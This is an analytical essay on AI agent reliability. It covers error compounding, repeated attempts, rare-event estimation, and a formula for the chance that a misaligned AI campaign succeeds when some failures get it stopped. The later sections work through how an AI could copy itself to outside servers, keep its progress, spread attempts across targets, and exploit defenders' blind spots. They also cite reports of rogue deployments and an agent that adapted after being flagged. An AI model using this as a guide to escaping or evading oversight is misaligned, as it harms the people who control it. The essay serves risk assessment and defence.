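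Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. Mistral Nemo, for example, completed 54 percent of the shortest tasks and 12 percent of the next group, compared with the 29 percent they expected. Their prediction assumes that each group is twice as long as the one before, although the limits of 5, 30 and 120 minutes suggest bigger jumps. On the longest tasks, all ten models did better than the same formula predicts. Some did better on these than on the previous group, including Llama 3.3 70B, which rose from 37 to 55 percent, and Qwen3 30B, which rose from 22 to 34 percent.

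Each group contains different tasks, so these recoveries don't show that agents become more reliable after two hours of work. The time a task takes people was also a poor guide to how much the agents had to do. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take people just as long needed 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest groups, the share of work completed fell from 90 to 44 percent in software but only from 74 to 71 percent in document processing.

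Some runs may fail because of steps that the agent can't do, or can't do reliably. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent had completed the first subtask rose from 1 percent on the shortest tasks to 25 percent on the longest. Khanal and colleagues read this as a sign that agents persist in their errors. But a run that fails on its first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors, so it is at least as likely that longer tasks start with harder subtasks.

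### What more steps, more copies and better checking can cure

Two agents can have the same success rate for different reasons. Suppose one slips on 1 percent of steps and so completes 37 percent of 100-step tasks. The other never slips, but 63 percent of the tasks contain a step it can't do. If ten copies of the first agent tried the same task, at least one would almost certainly succeed. If the first agent caught and corrected nine in ten of its slips, its success rate would rise to 90 percent. Neither change would raise the second agent's success rate.

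| Cause of failure | More steps in the same run | More copies | Better checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | Help if the agent uses them to check its work | Help, because each copy has a new chance | Helps |
| Errors that raise later error rates | May add further errors | Help if they start without the old mistakes | Helps most if it catches mistakes early |
| A step the agent can't do | Help only if there is another way to do the task | Don't help if they all have the same weakness | Reveals the failure but doesn't fix it |

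Copies of an agent can also vote on each step. If three copies do each step and the majority answer counts, an error rate of 1 percent per step falls to 0.03 percent, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004 percent to 74 percent. This requires that the task split into steps with comparable answers and that the copies make mistakes independently. Sinha and colleagues found that combining the answers of parallel runs did not match the gains from a larger model, which could be because the runs often made the same mistakes.

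Splitting a long task into pieces can lower an agent's success rate unless failed pieces are caught and retried. Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 80 percent to its short-task rate of 93 percent. But the whole task succeeds only if every piece does. With eight independent pieces at 93 percent each, the overall rate would be about 55 percent, compared with 80 percent without splitting. If a reliable check caught each failed piece and the agent could retry it once, the overall rate would be 96 percent.

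A restart can help an agent that is building on its own mistakes, as long as its notes don't repeat them. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad whose contents they saw on every turn. On tasks longer than half an hour, the notepad didn't improve any of the ten models' results and made six models' results worse. The exact reminders in Serval's experiment worked much better, but an agent's own notes can be wrong, and writing and rereading them takes extra steps and text.

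External checking can greatly raise an agent's success rate when there are clear rules to check against. Albayaydh and colleagues give the example of TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips under many constraints. GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6 percent of the time, and later reasoning models about 10 percent. Adding external programs that checked and criticised the plans raised the best result to about 65 percent.

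Without such a check, extra attempts can be wasted. Albayaydh and colleagues also describe a study of ten leading agents in which neither more reasoning nor more attempts reliably improved results, partly because an agent often couldn't tell which of its attempts had worked. This would be less of an obstacle to some misaligned aims. For example, an AI trying to copy itself to an outside server would know that an attempt had succeeded if it produced a working copy.

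### How far artificial tasks resemble open-ended work

The artificial tasks give a model less chance to recover from mistakes than most real work does. In Sinha and colleagues' task, one wrong sum makes every later total wrong unless another error cancels it, and the model gets no sign that it has made a mistake. Software projects produce error messages and failed tests, and a programmer can often fix a mistake hours later. Agents should therefore correct a larger share of their mistakes there, and their success should fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

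But real projects contain hard steps, which most of these experiments deliberately leave out. These steps require an agent to choose an approach and notice when it has chosen badly, and no failed test will show that it is solving the wrong problem. In September, OpenAI reported that humans had intervened in more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which suggests that people still corrected some of the agents' errors.

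The mechanisms probably apply to today's agents better than the numbers do. Large current models are unlikely to lose count as Qwen3-8B did, but any agent that relies on its own records can keep building on a wrong entry. We can't infer much about today's agents from the exact length at which Mittal's models failed, but it is still risky to assume that an agent that does short versions of a task perfectly can do the long version. In METR's more realistic tasks, repeated runs usually but not always have the same outcome, which suggests that some failures come from steps the agent can't do and others from slips that vary from run to run.

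An agent's chance of successfully pursuing a misaligned goal depends heavily on which mistakes it can repair before anyone notices. It could test its own code as easily as it does in assigned work, but it would have little chance to repair a mistake that immediately alerted someone, such as tripping a security alarm. If the agent made mistakes on 1 percent of steps, ten steps where it could repair none of them would carry about the same risk of failure as 100 steps where it could repair nine in ten.

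## What repeated attempts add to a small success rate

An agent that usually fails can still be likely to succeed at least once if it tries enough times. How many attempts it needs depends on its success rate and on how much the attempts have in common.

### Attempts with equal and independent chances

If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the pass@k formula with n in place of k. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5 percent gives the number of attempts that an agent needs for a 95 percent chance of success:

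$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with a small probability p, about 3/p attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. When p is 1 percent, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance, and 69 give a 50 percent chance. When p is 0.1 percent, a 95 percent chance takes 3,000 attempts.

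### When most targets are nearly impossible

A success rate of 1 percent may be an average over targets, such as individual companies' servers, that differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the success rate p varies between targets according to a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. With parameters a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, its mean, a/(a + b), is 1 percent. Then two-thirds of targets have a p below 0.1 percent, and a third have a p below one in a million. Only 6 percent of targets have a p above 5 percent, but they account for about two-thirds of the successes.

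Each failure is then evidence that the target is a hard one. After i failures at the same target, the next attempt has a 0.1/(10 + i) chance of success. That is 1 percent at the start, 0.09 percent after 100 failures and 0.03 percent after 300. The chance of at least one success in n attempts at one target is

$$P_n = 1-\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{0.1}{10+i}\right)$$

| Attempts at one target | Chance of success if every target has a p of 1 percent | Chance of success if p follows Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
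|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent | 7 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent | 22 percent |
| 300 | 95 percent | 29 percent |
| 3,000 | effectively 100 percent | 44 percent |

In the last column, it would take nearly 100 trillion attempts to reach 95 percent.

The Beta distribution is only an illustration, but METR's curve allows an even wider spread. With a β of 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon has an average success rate of 1 percent on seven-month projects. Zhao showed that this curve is compatible with each project having its own constant hazard. If that is the case, 87 percent of these projects have a success rate below one in a million. If runs are also independent, the agent would have a 6 percent chance of completing a randomly chosen project within 300 attempts, compared with 95 percent if all the projects were equally hard.

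### One target or many

An agent is much more likely to succeed if any target will do. If it makes one attempt at each of 300 targets drawn from the Beta distribution, its chance of at least one success is 95 percent, because each new target has the average success rate of 1 percent. Ten attempts at each of 30 targets would give 89 percent. An AI that wants to copy itself to any poorly protected server could spread its attempts this way, but not if it must first get past one developer's security.

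Spreading attempts across targets helps only if the targets differ in ways that affect whether the agent succeeds. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which one hidden factor decides whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds. For example, all 300 servers might run the same software. If there is a 1 percent chance that the agent knows a way into that software, its chance of success is 1 percent however many servers it tries.

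### What models and agents gain from more attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of repeated attempts, measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available coding model, solved 15.9 percent of the real software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250 attempts each. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt each.

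This is a large gain, but far smaller than the formula for equal chances predicts. If the model had a 15.9 percent chance on every problem, it would have solved 97 percent of them within 20 attempts. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. If its chance had been the same on every problem, it would have solved 86 percent with 10,000 attempts. Models from the Pythia family solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts.

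Brown and colleagues found that coverage often followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts has a similar proportional effect. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked why this happens when the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem should shrink exponentially. They confirmed that exponential decline for single problems, using data on mathematics problems and on attempts to get models to answer harmful requests. The average over many problems falls more slowly because the model solves the easier ones early, and those that remain are increasingly hard.

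They also proved that if the density of problems with a small success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1), then the share still unsolved after a large number of attempts k is proportional to k^(−b), which is a power law. The Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution has a b of 0.1, so ten times as many attempts would leave about 79 percent of the unsolved targets still unsolved. The reverse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law in coverage suggests that many problems are very hard. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of hard cases. It complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, and its failure rate fell faster than a power law.

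An evaluator can use this result to forecast the gain from more attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the spread of success rates from a limited number of runs and calculate b from it. On artificial data, their method had about a tenth of the error of the usual one, which extends a line through the measured coverage. However, an evaluator can't use any limited number of runs to distinguish a problem with a one-in-a-billion chance of success from an impossible one, so the forecast can't show whether coverage will eventually stop rising.

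Recent agents show the same pattern. In November 2026, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, tested 11 agents on 250 tasks, with four attempts at each. The researchers had planted security flaws in real software, and the agents had to find and fix them within an hour without being told what they were. These are the results for three of the agents:

| Agent | Success with one attempt | At least one success in four | Tasks passed every time | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks never passed |
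|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1 percent | 79.2 percent | 132 | 66 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2 percent | 72.8 percent | 138 | 44 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6 percent | 73.6 percent | 92 | 92 | 66 |

If each model had been equally likely to succeed on every task, all three would have passed at least 96 percent of tasks in four attempts. Refusals may explain part of the shortfall, because a model that declined a task for safety reasons was counted as failing it.

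DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was clearly worse than GPT-6 Astra with one attempt and slightly better with four. An evaluation that reports only average success can therefore underrate an agent that will get many attempts. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) reports a similar reversal among versions of the software around a model, tested with 128 runs on each of 300 questions. The version with the highest average success was not the one that solved the most questions in at least one run.

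Combining different agents also raises coverage. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 198 of the CWE-bench tasks at least once, while the three leading agents together passed 226. The comparison favours the group, which had 12 attempts at each task instead of four. But Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and failed every attempt at 17 that GPT-6 Astra passed. A campaign by several kinds of AI could therefore succeed against targets that copies of one AI would keep missing.

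Even a few dozen attempts can leave many problems unsolved. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), small agents had 32 attempts at each question in three benchmarks. With the best training method, they solved 76 percent of the questions at least once on a web research benchmark and 70 percent on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, but only 34 percent of the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

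More attempts also can't make up for attempts that are too short. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes measuring success against both the number of attempts and the number of rounds of interaction allowed in each. If a project takes at least 200 rounds, an agent that has to stop after 100 will fail however often it tries. An evaluation with short time limits could therefore find no successes, even if the agent would occasionally succeed with more time.

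### When a rare success is usable

A rare success helps an agent or its user only if someone or something can tell that the attempt succeeded, little is lost when an attempt fails, and failures do not change the situation for later attempts.

Recognising success is easy for some tasks and very hard for others. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when the researchers chose one answer per problem without an answer key, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the same increase in attempts raised the share answered correctly from 40.5 to 41.4 percent at best.

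Even a fairly accurate check can be too weak to identify successes reliably when they are rare. Suppose that 1 percent of attempts succeed, and that a check accepts every success but also wrongly accepts 1 percent of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, it would accept 100 successes and 99 failures, so about half of the accepted attempts would be failures.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that attacks on computer systems don't have this problem. An attacker can tell when a break-in has worked, while a repaired program may still contain another flaw that nobody has found. The same number of attempts may therefore help an attacker more than a defender. Success at some misaligned aims would be harder to check. An AI that tried to steer a research field by giving subtly bad advice might be unable to tell which attempts had worked.

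The price of a rare success is simple to calculate when every attempt has the same chance. If an attempt costs c, the average cost per success is

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

On CWE-bench, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $1.85 on average. At its success rate of 67.1 percent, that is $2.76 per success. An attempt by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 4 cents, or about 7 cents per success. If each agent succeeded in 1 percent of attempts at a harder task, at the same cost per attempt, a success would cost $185 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $4 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Checking whether each attempt succeeded could cost far more. A person who spent an hour checking each attempt, at $100 an hour, would add $10,000 to the cost of each success.

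These prices are for attempts of an hour or less, and each attempt at a project that takes a human weeks would cost more. The formula also fails when an agent keeps trying one target of unknown difficulty. At $1.85 per attempt, a target with a one in a million chance of success per attempt would cost $1.85 million on average. If the chance of success varies across targets according to the Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, some targets are so hard that the average cost across all targets of continuing until success is infinite. A sensible attacker would give up on a target after enough failures and try another.

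A failed attempt can also change the odds for later ones. It may use up an opportunity or lead people to stop the agent, in which case the agent never gets its 300 attempts. But it can help the next attempt if it leaves something behind, such as a stolen password or notes.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how much such leftovers matter. In their model, a project consists of m milestones that the agent must pass in order, and each try at a milestone succeeds with probability p. The agent has B tries in total. When the chance of finishing is small, it is approximately

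$$Bp^m \ \text{(each failure erases all progress)}, \qquad \frac{(Bp)^m}{m!} \ \text{(the agent keeps its progress)}$$

Suppose a task has four milestones, and an agent gets 100 tries, each with a 10 percent chance of reaching the next milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must succeed four times in a row, and its chance of finishing is about 0.9 percent. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is 99 percent. (The second figure is calculated exactly, because the approximation doesn't apply when success is likely.) An agent that can save its progress between attempts can therefore be dangerous at a level of reliability that would otherwise make it almost harmless. Developers could lower the risk by removing what a failed attempt leaves behind, for instance by changing passwords and wiping the machines the agent used.

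### Estimating success rates too small to observe

The rule of 3/p also limits what an evaluator can learn from failures. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take 3 million attempts without a success, far too many to run when each attempt is a long project. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate small success rates indirectly.

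One approach, which Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024, divides a task into milestones. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as though it had completed the earlier ones, measures how often it reaches the next, and multiplies these rates. If an agent passes each of four milestones 10 percent of the time, its overall success rate is one in 10,000. An evaluator would need about 10,000 complete runs to see one success, but 100 runs from each starting point would produce about ten successes at each milestone.

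Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this method on ten tasks that agents completed often enough to measure the true success rate. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, only one true rate fell outside the method's 97.5 percent confidence interval. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, as most real uses would, seven fell outside. The method underestimated success because agents had found other routes to the answer. The researchers had chosen tasks with a strict order of steps, so the error could be larger on open-ended projects.

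Phuong and colleagues also proposed a method for tasks that an agent can't complete even in pieces. At each step, a human expert reads several possible next actions, starting with the one the model is most likely to take, and picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks the i-th action, the estimated success rate is multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is one half even when the model's first choice is right, so the method would give a perfect agent an estimated success rate of one in 1,024 on a ten-step task. Højmark and colleagues found that the method's estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true rates. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they can make a capable agent look safe.

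Estimating the success rate of one attempt is not enough if the agent will make many. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a test in which two early Gemini models had failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. If each failure erases all progress, then under their assumptions we can be 97.5 percent confident that a campaign of up to 185 tries has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task. If the agent keeps its progress, that limit holds for only up to ten tries. Both results also assume that the agent has no other route to the goal and does no better in a real campaign than it did in the test.

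Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a different version of the problem. A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. Each request has some probability of producing a harmful answer, and much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. The researchers found that it often follows the pattern

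$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\gamma}$$

They estimate the constants C and γ from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose, for example, that Q is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for n = 100 and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for n = 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, Q is about one in 460 for n = 10,000 and one in 60 for n = 100,000. A test of a thousand requests could miss this risk if it recorded only one answer to each.

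Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72 percent. Some errors were much larger, and the average corresponded to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

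They also applied the method to misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The model answered multiple-choice questions under many sets of instructions, and the forecast of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned option was off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had made that option more likely than not. These results come from single answers to artificial questions, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent would carry out a long plan. The forecasts also depend on later requests resembling those in the test, but an attacker would adapt.

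Newer methods try to estimate tiny probabilities by making the event more common. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model until it produces the event often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model produces an output one time in ten and the original produces it one time in ten million, each occurrence counts as one-millionth of an occurrence. For one group of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as repeatedly running the original model.

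*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead scores each output by how close it is to the event. It keeps the highest-scoring outputs, generates variations of them, and repeats this with a higher threshold each time. The estimated probability is the product of the shares of outputs that passed each threshold. This resembles the milestone method but doesn't require a fixed sequence of subtasks.

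These methods are still far from measuring an agent's chance of completing a long project. Yang and colleagues used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates for hundreds of events took so many runs. Their correction also multiplies together a ratio of probabilities for every token, so small differences between the original and altered models can make the estimates very unstable over a long run. A score for progress is also hard to define, because an agent may look close to finishing a project after making a mistake that will ruin it.

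## How reliable a dangerous agent must be when failures can be noticed

An agent that rarely succeeds may need hundreds of attempts, but people may stop it if they notice its early failures. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much protection this gives. Some think an AI could cause a catastrophe only if it were highly reliable, because the work is long and hard and people would respond to its failures. Others think rare success would be enough, because an AI may get many chances and some successes would be irreversible.

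### The case that danger requires high reliability

In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and argued that it was too weak to pose either of two dangers: making AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or "rogue replication", in which an AI acquires its own resources, runs on them independently of people and evades shutdown. The model's 50 percent horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR's worst-case estimate of the horizon OpenAI's models would reach by April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and it judged that even 20 hours would be too low for either danger.

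METR reasoned that an agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer projects, and that its 80 percent horizon would probably be about a quarter as long. Agents did worse outside benchmarks. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine. Police and fraud investigators would also work against a replicating AI, and METR expected this to demand "significant robustness and reliability" in much more complex operations.

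An argument like this can go out of date quickly. By May 2026, METR had put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, above METR's worst case for OpenAI's models. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* described a METR investigation which found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Doubling the pace of progress is still far from making researchers ten times as fast, though the two figures measure different things.

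METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that they could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. The agents could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating opponents.

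This conclusion depends on a company investigating, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The companies could also withdraw without explanation and redact their own information. METR says it left out some unflattering claims because they were hard to defend and mattered little to its assessment.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI, as they have of earlier technologies such as electricity. They argue that a system will have to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone lets it make important decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They also expect the main defences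 to lie outside the AI, in better cybersecurity, hardened infrastructure and existing financial and safety controls. They think agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world.

Their examples show this process both working and failing. Cruise, a self-driving car company, had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo and fell behind after losing its licence. But a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests and then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such tests also measure only how well a system does its assigned work, so an AI could pass them all and then pursue a misaligned aim with a 1 percent chance of success. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an AI might behave well only until it had more power, but see this as an engineering problem that developers can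 address, partly by using AI to detect deception.

### The case that one success is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that people will get only one try at building a superintelligence, an AI vastly smarter than humans, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again.

He anticipates the reply that people will have many smaller chances to learn. In 1940 France could lose a single engagement with the German army without losing the war, but after its defeat it had no second chance to plan its defences. People may likewise be able to recover from many mistakes within a project and still have only one try at the project as a whole. An error can also destroy the means of correcting it. In 1982, engineers sent a software update to NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software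 that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact.

Yudkowsky argues that tests on weaker AIs can't settle the question, because people can only run experiments they would survive. An AI in such an experiment can't kill everyone, and if it reasons correctly, it will know that. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he tells listeners that doubting things will go well on "the first really serious, really critical try" is enough reason to worry, even if they don't accept his detailed predictions.

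Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develop the argument in a book. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central claim unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI.

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) defines the critical point as the first time an AI could take over if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on the AI choosing not to try, rather than on its being unable to succeed. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to keep any single AI from reaching that point, and that they can learn from lesser failures, for instance by catching an AI in an attempted takeover. The first Moon landing succeeded because engineers had learned enough from safer work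 that resembled it. A central worry about AI is that safer work won't resemble the real case closely enough. A reader replying to Yudkowsky similarly said that the disagreement is about how much the lessons carry over, and that Yudkowsky's essay gives no way to estimate this.

Yudkowsky counts people's tries, and he expects a superintelligence to win. For weaker agents, we have to count the AI's tries instead. If one of many attempts succeeds and nobody can reverse it, the failures may not matter. The attempts needn't belong to one plan. Carlsmith describes AIs that separately escape and seek power, perhaps without knowing about each other, until people can no longer correct the situation. People would have a better chance of coping with two escapes six months apart than with two escapes only days apart.

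### One formula for both arguments

A simple model puts the two arguments in the same terms. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads people to stop the AI for good with probability d. The AI keeps trying until it succeeds or people stop it.

Let P be the probability that the whole campaign succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), it fails and the AI remains free, which puts the AI back where it started. So

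$$P = p + (1-p)(1-d)P, \qquad P = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (p) | d = 50 percent | d = 10 percent | d = 1 percent | d = 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | 1 percent | 9 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 9 percent | 50 percent | 91 percent |
| 10 percent | 18 percent | 53 percent | 92 percent | 99 percent |
| 80 percent | 89 percent | 98 percent | 99.8 percent | 99.98 percent |

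An agent's overall chance of success depends on the size of p relative to d. An agent that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts has only a 2 percent chance overall if half of its failures lead people to stop it. If only one failure in a thousand leads people to stop it, its chance is 91 percent, slightly better than that of an agent that succeeds in 80 percent of attempts but is stopped after half of its failures.

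The odds that the campaign succeeds are the odds for a single attempt divided by d, so cutting d by a factor of ten multiplies the campaign's odds by ten. The campaign has an even chance when p is about equal to d, if both are small. Its chance stays below 1 percent only if p is below about a hundredth of d, which is about 0.1 percent when d is 10 percent. Even if people stopped the AI after every failure, the campaign would still have the chance p of succeeding on its first attempt.

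In these terms, METR argued in 2025 that p was tiny, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that d is large. Yudkowsky expects p to be large for a superintelligence, in which case d makes little difference. These claims could all be true if they are about different AIs.

### Where the simple model breaks down

People may notice a failure without stopping the AI. If they notice half of all failures but stop the AI after only one in 50 of those, d is 1 percent, and an agent with a p of 1 percent has an even chance. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that alarming events do change institutions, citing Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shook Americans' confidence in their lead in science. But Sputnik was a rival's public success, and an AI's failed attempt inside a company is easier to overlook. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent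 root-cause investigations*, METR asked AI companies in 2026 to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. This request suggests that companies can't be relied on to learn from every failure.

People may also respond late. In the cases that Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* discusses, people took at least several days to detect the unwanted behaviour, and sometimes weeks or months. If p is 1 percent and d is 50 percent, being able to make ten more attempts before people stop it raises the AI's chance of success from 2 to 11 percent, and a hundred more attempts raise it to 64 percent. Many copies acting at once would have the same advantage, because all of them could finish before anyone responded to the first failure.

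However, the formula assumes the AI can keep trying indefinitely, and it may not have the time or opportunities. With a p of 1 percent and a d of 0.1 percent, its chance of success is 91 percent with unlimited attempts, but about 10 percent with only ten.

Even if people stop one dangerous AI, a later one could succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to shut down and redesign a misbehaving system, but the new version might have the same fault. If each of 35 AIs independently had a 2 percent chance of a successful campaign, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 50 percent.

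Both the AI and the people defending against it may learn from its failures. Suppose that people never stop the AI, but after each failure they fix a weakness, which halves the AI's chance of success on the next attempt. An AI that starts with a 1 percent chance then has at most a 2 percent chance of succeeding, however often it tries, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2.

An AI that keeps what it has learned could improve instead. In one case that Transformer describes, an agent changed its behaviour after someone flagged what it was doing. If an AI's chance of success doubled after every failure, from 1 percent to 2, 4 and so on up to 100, its campaign would have a 6 percent chance of succeeding with a d of 50 percent, compared with 2 percent without learning. With a d of 10 percent, learning would raise the campaign's chance from 9 to 59 percent. Learning therefore helps an AI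 much more when people don't stop it after most of its failures.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the AI keeps attacking the same target, and that each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success against one target in ten and no chance against the others, so that p still averages 1 percent. If d is 1 percent, the AI's overall chance of success is 9 percent instead of 50. If d is 50 percent, its chance is about 2 percent with or without independence, because people usually stop it before it can make many attempts.

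A shared flaw on the defenders' side is more dangerous. If people have an independent 50 percent chance of stopping the AI after each failure, an agent with a p of 1 percent has about a 2 percent chance of eventually succeeding. But people might always stop the AI after one kind of failed attempt and never notice another kind. If an AI makes only one kind of attempt and is equally likely to make either, d still averages 50 percent, but the AI's overall chance of success is about 50 percent, because an AI that nobody stops will eventually succeed. A good average record of catching failures is therefore weak evidence of safety if people keep missing the same kind.

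### Long chains of stages

If a catastrophe takes ten stages and an AI has an 80 percent chance of completing each, independently and without retries, it completes all ten only 11 percent of the time. With a 99 percent chance at each stage, it completes all ten 90 percent of the time. The claim that an AI must be highly reliable to be dangerous rests on this arithmetic. But with only a 63 percent chance at each stage, it would still complete all ten about 1 percent of the time, so a long chain of stages doesn't rule out rare success.

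Retries help a great deal. If an AI can repeat a failed stage without losing the earlier ones, the campaign formula applies to each stage separately:

| After a failed stage | Ten stages at 80 percent each | Ten stages at 99 percent each |
|---|---|---|
| The project ends | 11 percent | 90 percent |
| The AI retries, with d = 50 percent | 31 percent | 95 percent |
| The AI retries, with d = 10 percent | 78 percent | 99 percent |
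| The AI retries, with d = 1 percent | 98 percent | 99.9 percent |

Few real projects would have the same d throughout. An AI might be able to retry its planning or programming many times without being noticed, then reach a stage where a failure would alert everyone. If it could freely repeat eight of the ten stages and had only one try at each of the other two, with an 80 percent chance of passing each, it would succeed 64 percent of the time. Its chance of success therefore depends more on how many stages allow only one try than on how many stages there are. Yudkowsky's warning that a project can be one-shot even though most of its parts allow retries applies to an AI's plan as well as to people's.

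### When one mistake is fatal

METR's horizons are a poor guide to those unforgiving stages. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR explains that very few of its tasks punish a single mistake, partly because human completion times would have been more expensive to collect for tasks that did. It also says that its task environments mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them, whereas real ones often change on their own. METR notes that its first suite did include tasks that involved writing code to withstand an adversary, but these were only five of the 170.

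METR looked for the effect of such differences by scoring its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources and changing surroundings. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half, though the models all dated from early 2025 or before. Success had improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks, so the results suggest that messiness lowers an agent's success but don't show that it slows progress.

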